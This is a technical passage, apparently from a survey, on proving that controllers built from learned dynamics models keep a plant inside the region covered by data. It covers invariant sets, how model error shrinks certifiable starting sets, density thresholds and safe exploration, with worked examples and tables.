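Ramadan and colleagues act earlier, when the engineer designs the controller. They start with a standard method that fits a linear model to the data and chooses u = Kx to minimise a long-run average of squared states and controls. Each K produces a predicted long-run covariance Σ of the states, and they add a penalty proportional to the squared difference between Σ and the covariance of the recorded states. A second version penalises differences in the joint distribution of states and controls. Both versions remain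 convex, and the second takes about six milliseconds to solve for a plant with two state variables.

The test plant is linear except for a term x₂²/9, which has little effect near the data but grows quickly beyond them. In a harder variant, the effect of the control also depends on the state. Each trial records 500 steps under an initial controller, then designs a new controller and runs it for 2,000 steps. The table shows the share of 1,000 trials in which both state variables stayed below a high limit.

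| Penalty | First plant | Harder variant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 15.1% |
| On states, weight 20 | 83.7% | 45.5% |
| On states, weight 1,000 | 98.5% | 43.9% |
| On states and controls together | not tested | 99.7% |

In the harder variant, increasing the weight on states fifty-fold did not help, but including the controls in the penalty almost eliminated the failures. This supports defining coverage over state-control pairs. However, part of the success comes from barely changing the controller. In one trial, the joint penalty changed it only from −0.2x₁ − 9.0x₂ to −0.19x₁ − 8.5x₂. Ramadan and colleagues suggest starting with a heavy penalty and reducing it gradually as new data come in.

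Matching a covariance can't keep every pair in D. Even if the new pairs follow the same Gaussian distribution as the old ones, 5% of them lie outside the ellipsoid that holds 95% of the data, which is about 100 pairs in 2,000 steps.

### Could invariant sets for neural models supply the proof?

Li and colleagues compute control-invariant sets for ReLU models by dividing the permitted states into boxes and repeatedly discarding boxes that fail a test. In each round, a box passes if a mixed-integer solver finds a single control that interval bounds show will move the whole box into the union of the remaining boxes. The procedure splits boxes that fail and tests the pieces, down to a minimum size, then discards any that still fail. When a round discards nothing, every remaining box has a control that returns it to the set, so the set is invariant for the model. The number of boxes is finite,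 so the procedure always stops, although it may end with an empty set.

An example is the model 1.2x + u, with the range from −1 to 1 divided into boxes of width 0.25. The strongest correction moves the box from 0.75 to 1 to the interval from 0.8 to 1.1, which extends past 1, so the procedure discards that box in round 1. The set then ends at 0.75. The box from 0.5 to 0.75 moves to the interval from 0.5 to 0.8, so the procedure keeps it in round 1 but discards it in round 2. The box from 0.25 to 0.5 moves to the interval from 0.2 to 0.5, so the procedure keeps it in every round. The same happens on the negative side, and the procedure ends with the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, which is the largest invariant set.

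Two changes would turn this into a proof that the plant stays in D. First, the solver would have to choose a control for which the whole box of states, paired with that control, lies in D. If D consists of grid cells, this needs the same kind of constraint that already forces the next box into the surviving set. Second, the procedure would have to widen each next box by the model error bound ε. With ε = 0.02 and boxes of width 0.1, it would end with the interval from −0.4 to 0.4. The earlier induction would then cover every time step, because it would use the same set at each one. Li and colleagues make neither change, so this would be a new combination of existing parts.

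The learned methods could still supply candidates. An engineer could start the procedure from the states where a learned G or B permits some control, and the procedure would discard the boxes that fail. Errors in the learned function would then shrink the final set but could not invalidate the proof.

The main obstacle is dimension. Li and colleagues report that each optimisation problem grows only linearly with the number of neurons, but the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With twenty boxes per variable, six variables require 64 million boxes and twelve require about 4 × 10¹⁵. Processing many boxes in parallel helps only to a limited extent.

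Ye, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*, reduce the number of controls that must be tested. Their model is a known equation plus a neural network that corrects it. They bound its predictions by functions that are linear in the control. These bounds divide the possible controls into finitely many regions, and every control in a region gives the same test result, so testing one from each is enough. They also compute an outer approximation, a set that contains the largest invariant set. A state outside it is certainly irrecoverable for the model, whereas Li and colleagues may discard a recoverable state because its box is too coarse.

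*Data driven synthesis of provable invariant sets via stochastically sampled data* (2025) constructs provable invariant sets without a learned model, using recorded pairs of current and next states and a Lipschitz bound for the plant. The Lipschitz bound limits where states near a recorded state can go next, so the method needs no model error bound. But the recordings do not include the control input separately, so the result applies only to the controller in use during recording. The proof also depends on the Lipschitz bound being correct, which samples alone cannot establish.

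## How the restriction shrinks what can be proved

An invariant set inside D gives a proof for all time, but it may be very small, or the verifier may not find one. The engineer can then ask an easier question, which is how many starting states stay covered for N steps. These form the *certifiable initial set* for N steps. It contains every state from which the reachable sets, widened by ε at each step, lie in D at every step up to and including N. (The earlier proof obligation stopped one step sooner, so a start in this set also has a valid reachable set at step N + 1.)

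The set can only shrink as N grows, because a start that stays covered for N + 1 steps also stays covered for the first N. In a reach-avoid problem like the one in *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, however, allowing more steps can enlarge the set of provable starts, because slow trajectories have more time to reach the goal. A start whose reachable set leaves D before reaching the goal still stays unproved, no matter how many steps the engineer allows.

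### What remains of the interval after N steps

In the running example, the model is x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) and D runs from −1 to 1. Without model error, a start at h reaches 1.2^N·h after N steps, so the certifiable set has half-width 1.2^(−N). With ε = 0.05, the errors from all N steps, each multiplied by 1.2 at every later step, add up to 0.25(1.2^N − 1). The half-width is then

(1 − 0.25(1.2^N − 1))/1.2^N.

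The last column of the table is for a different loop, x(t+1) = 0.8x(t).

| Steps | 1.2x, no error | 1.2x, ε = 0.05 | 0.8x, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.833 | 0.792 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.579 | 0.473 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.402 | 0.252 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.279 | 0.099 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.233 | 0.041 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.194 | none | 1 |

By step 9, the accumulated error alone is 1.04, so the proof fails even if the trajectory starts at exactly zero. Making the model error ε ten times smaller extends the longest possible proof only from 8 steps to 20, and making it a hundred times smaller extends it only to 32.

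For the restriction to exclude no starting states at any horizon, the closed loop must move every state at the edge of D inwards by at least ε. With ε = 0.05, the loop 0.8x meets this condition and maps the interval from −1 to 1 into the interval from −0.85 to 0.85. The loop 0.97x also converges to zero, but it moves a state at 1 inwards by only 0.03, so the state can end up at 1.02. Under this loop, no start stays provably covered for more than 30 steps.

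With more variables, the shape of D matters too. Suppose a loop rotates the state by 45 degrees at each step and multiplies its length by 0.8, with no model error. If D is a disc centred on zero, the whole disc can be certified. If D is the square from −1 to 1 in both variables, the corner (1, 1) moves to (0, 1.13), which is outside D. The first step therefore removes 2.7% of the square from the certifiable set, near the corners, and later steps remove nothing more.

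### Separating the sources of loss

The next table adds the sources of loss one at a time, for seven steps of the loop 1.2x.

| Source added | Half-width |
|---|---|
| None (the whole of D) | 1 |
| The loop's own expansion | 0.279 |
| Model error of 0.05 | 0.099 |
| Computed sets 5% too wide at every step | 0.044 |
| A density threshold that trims D to [−0.9, 0.9] | 0.024 |

The loop actually leaves D from starts beyond 0.279, so a better verifier can't recover those starts. The engineer would need a larger D or a different controller. The other three sources together remove more than 90% of what is left, and the engineer can reduce them by improving the model, the verifier or the choice of threshold.

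Each of these losses is worse in higher dimensions. Trimming 5% from every width of a box leaves 54% of its volume in 12 dimensions and 2.5% in 72. Volume can overstate the problem, though, because trimming the edges of D does no harm if the engineer only needs starts near the middle. The number of directions in which the loop expands usually matters more. With no model error, a seven-step proof covers 28% of the volume if one of twelve variables grows by a factor of 1.2 per step and the rest shrink, but only about two ten-millionths if all twelve grow at that rate.

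### How computed sets outgrow the true ones

Shen and Chou measured over-approximation on a simulated quadrotor. They divided the volume of each computed set by the volume of a box around sampled trajectories, and repeated this for horizons up to five times as long as in their main tests. The table shows the median ratios.

| Horizon | 1× | 2× | 3× | 4× | 5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned dynamics, discrete time | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.88 | 1.89 | 1.89 |
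| Neural controller, continuous time | 1.86 | 2.16 | 3.83 | 3.87 | 18.6 |
| Neural controller, initial set split into 8 | 1.92 | 2.98 | 3.83 | 3.04 | 6.24 |

If the computed set is 18.6 times too large and still has to fit inside D, the true set can fill at most about 5% of D's volume. If that excess is spread evenly over the quadrotor's 12 state variables, however, each width is only about 28% too large. The continuous-time medians leave out the worst cases, the runs in which the computed volume became infinite. This happened in 42% of the continuous-time runs, and splitting reduced it to 24%. Leaving these runs out is probably why some of the medians fall as the horizon grows.

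Neither setting quite matches the loop that an engineer with a learned plant needs to verify. In the discrete-time setting, the model follows a planned list of controls, with no controller reacting to the state. The continuous-time tests apparently use the quadrotor's known equations.

Splitting works less well when there are many variables. For a simulated ten-joint arm with 40 state variables, Shen and Chou divided the initial set into 512 pieces, enough to halve only nine of the variables once. This removed 29% of the excess width of the hand's reachable set in one direction and 54% in the other. Computing time was not the obstacle, since splitting raised it from 0.05 to 0.39 seconds on a graphics processor.

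*A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis* (2021) already noted that tight sets required computationally intensive splitting, and described long-horizon verification as an open challenge even for small networks. Tighter sets also don't always let a verifier prove more. In tests of a system with a switching controller, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) varied the number of branches the verifier could follow at each step. Adding branches kept reducing the total reachable area, but beyond 50 it did not improve the distance the verifier could prove safe.

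A forward calculation tests one candidate initial set at a time, so an engineer may have to try many. The engineer can instead start from the required final set and work backwards to the states that lead into it. Any approximation must then shrink the computed set rather than enlarge it, because every state in it is supposed to be proved to reach the final set. *BURNS* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2026) gives an algorithm that computes such sets for loops containing neural networks. The algorithm over-approximates the dynamics, so it could presumably include an error bound ε in the same way.

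### Choosing the density threshold

A looser density threshold enlarges D, which gives trajectories more room, but it also admits pairs with fewer recordings nearby, so ε rises. Knuth and colleagues face this trade-off when they decide which badly fitted recordings to discard. They chose the cut-off by hand, and it ranged from 3 to 8 standard deviations above the mean error, depending on the experiment.

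The best threshold depends on the horizon. Suppose four thresholds give the following regions and error bounds for the loop 1.2x. The table shows the half-width of the certifiable set.

| D | ε | 1 step | 2 steps | 7 steps | 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 to 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.492 | 0.401 | 0.131 | 0.023 |
| −0.8 to 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.650 | 0.525 | 0.151 | 0.001 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.05 | 0.792 | 0.618 | 0.099 | none |
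| −1.2 to 1.2 | 0.15 | 0.875 | 0.604 | none | none |
| −1.2 to 1.2 | varies with x | 0.958 | 0.782 | 0.280 | 0.083 |

The largest region is best for a one-step horizon and the smallest is best for a twelve-step horizon, because early errors have more time to grow over twelve steps. An engineer who fixes the threshold before choosing the horizon could easily lose most of the provable starting states.

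The last row doesn't depend on choosing a single threshold. It uses the largest region, but at each state it applies the error bound of the smallest region containing that state, much like the local bound of Chou and colleagues. Early steps near zero add an error of only 0.01, and the bound of 0.05 applies only when a trajectory nears the edge. For seven steps, this nearly doubles the best result from a single threshold.

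### Collecting data where proofs fail

The earlier query for an uncovered step returns a trajectory and the pair at which it leaves D, so the engineer knows where to record more data. Cao and Coogan, in *Safe Learning-based Predictive Control from Efficient Reachability*, automate a similar idea for a plant with an unknown, state-dependent disturbance. Their controller explores while avoiding unsafe regions until it can reach the goal with high probability. The reachable boxes it computes improve as it collects measurements.

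The amount of new data can be large. In the running example without model error, D must extend to 1.79 to cover all starts from −0.5 to 0.5 for seven steps, and it must be 20% wider for each further step. If twelve variables all grow at that rate, each extra step multiplies the volume of D by 8.9. The number of recordings grows by the same factor if the engineer keeps the spacing between them the same.

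New recordings may also show that the proof was never possible. In the original example, recording data above 1 would change the six-step verdict for starts above 0.493 from "unknown" to "unsafe", which is useful but does not enlarge the certifiable set.

### Expanding the covered region safely

To record above 1, the engineer has to drive the plant to states where its behaviour is unknown. Safe expansion does this in small steps. Suppose, as before, that the plant's next state changes by at most 3 per unit change in its current state, and that a fallback can lower the next state by 0.25. At x = 1 the next state is 1.2. From a state x above 1, the fallback therefore brings the plant to at most

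1.2 + 3(x − 1) − 0.25.

This is at most 1 when x is at most 1.017, so the engineer can safely record up to that point. Each new recording makes it safe to go slightly further.

If the plant continues to follow 1.2x, the limit of the safe region approaches 1.25, beyond which the fallback can't bring the plant back. The limit grows slowly, reaching 1.125 after ten rounds and 1.187 after twenty. If the plant gets steeper above 1, as in the original example, the limit approaches 1.025 instead, which is the true limit of recovery there, and the plant never crosses it. In both cases the recordings stop far short of 1.79, so this fallback can't supply the data for the seven-step proof.

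Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) developed this idea for nonlinear plants in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*. Their safe region is the set of states where a Lyapunov function v is at most some number c. A Gaussian process, fitted to the recordings so far, gives an upper limit on v at the next state that holds with a chosen probability. If that limit is below the current value of v throughout the region, every trajectory stays in the region and converges to the target state. The algorithm looks for the controller that allows the largest c. It then finds the state-control pairs from which the next state must still lie in the region, and records the plant at whichever of these pairs has the most uncertain prediction.

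They prove that, with the chosen probability, the computed region always lies inside the true one and no recording takes the plant out of it. After finitely many recordings, the algorithm has explored at least as much as an ideal learner that starts from the same safe set and is given the effect of every safe pair to within a small tolerance. In their test on a simulated pendulum, the algorithm started with a model that had the wrong mass and no friction. After 50 recordings, the computed region had grown but was still inside the true one, and the pendulum had never fallen.

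Wu and colleagues object that such proofs rest on assumptions that do not hold in practice. The pendulum test partly supports this objection. The theoretical confidence limits were too cautious for efficient learning, so Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed them at two standard deviations, which makes the probability apply to each state separately rather than to the whole region. The theory also needs an initial safe controller and a known bound on how complicated the model's errors can be, which the recordings can't supply.

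The computation needed for checking also limits what can be proved. The algorithm tests v on a grid of states and uses Lipschitz constants to cover the states in between. Suppose v falls by at least 0.1 at every grid point, and the size of this fall changes by at most 2.8 per unit of distance, measured as the sum of the absolute coordinate differences. Every state must then be within 0.036 of a grid point. If each variable ranges from −1 to 1, the grid needs about 3,100 points for two variables, 2 × 10¹³ for six and 2 × 10³⁰ for twelve.

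A badly chosen v also leaves some starting states uncertified, because the certified region has to be a level set of v. If the true region is an ellipse ten times as long as it is wide and the level sets are circles, the largest circle inside it covers only 10% of its area. *The Lyapunov Neural Network* (2018) therefore trains a network to serve as v and adapts its level sets to the shape of the true region. The network's structure ensures that it always yields a valid certificate.

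Many safe-learning methods need to reset the plant between experiments, which is often impossible outside a laboratory. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, remove this requirement. At each stage, their method chooses a plan that is safe, and returns to a known safe set, under every model that fits the data so far. Under at least one of those models, the plan also visits an informative state. If the plant follows that model, the method records data at that state. If not, the difference rules out some of the models. They prove that this learns the dynamics to within a chosen tolerance in finite time, although noise limits how small the tolerance can be. The guarantee covers only policies that the method can reach by gradually changing a known safe one. A safe policy that can't be reached this way, such as one that goes through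 the unrecorded doorway, may stay undiscovered.

In *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data*, Choi, Strong and colleagues (2025) tested safe expansion on a simulated tiltrotor and measured how much of the true safe set it recovered. A tiltrotor takes off like a helicopter and tilts its rotors forward to cruise. Its state in the simulation consists of airspeed, flight path angle and rotor tilt. For each recorded control, their method uses Lipschitz constants to bound how differently the aircraft could respond at a nearby state, without fitting a model. It assumes the worst response within those bounds and picks the control whose worst response is best. The safe set contains the states from which the aircraft can, under that assumption, return to a region where a backup controller is known to work.

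Each round started new flights near the boundary of the current safe set, where better data would help most. After 20 rounds and 43,000 recordings, the verified set contained 51.6% of the true safe set's volume, and every flight had been safe. In three dimensions, this means the verified set was about 80% as wide as the true one in each dimension. The same shortfall per dimension would leave only 7% of the volume in twelve dimensions. Each round already took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor, with a grid of nearly a million states, so the method could not be used with twelve variables in this form. The result also depends on the Lipschitz constants, which were estimated from published flight data.

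*Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) still faces these limits. It uses a Gaussian process to correct a linear model, and reports no safety violations on a polynomial benchmark and a simulated three-tank process. It leaves for future work both making the method less cautious and scaling it to more variables.

### Changing the controller

If the loop expands at the edge of D, a different controller may recover more starts than new data would. In the earlier version of the model with a correction, x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), where u lies between −0.1 and 0.1 and D contains all these controls. If the controller applies u = −0.4x, cut off at those limits, and ε = 0.05, the half-width of the interval of starts covered for seven steps rises from 0.099 to 0.459. Starts between −0.25 and 0.25 stay covered forever, whereas without the correction no start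 stayed covered for nine steps.

Training can search for such controllers directly. Wu and colleagues first train a controller that they can verify over a short horizon, then lengthen the horizon step by step and retrain. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) trains a controller together with its Lyapunov function. The training region can limit the region that the method certifies, so the method enlarges the training region during training. With a learned dynamics model, D imposes a similar limit, but the engineer can't enlarge D without new recordings.

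Shen and Chou also train the dynamics model with a penalty on the size of the computed reachable sets, which produced much tighter sets with only slightly worse predictions. Such a penalty could make the model contract where the plant does not. Inside D, this would make ε larger, so the engineer should estimate ε after this training.

A new controller also produces new state-control pairs. In the example, the correction helps only because D contains controls from −0.1 to 0.1 at every state. If the engineer had recorded the plant only with u = 0, the corrected loop would leave D on its first step from any state except zero. Recordings made under a stabilising controller with added noise, as in the earlier comparison with random controls, are more likely to contain the corrections needed for a proof.
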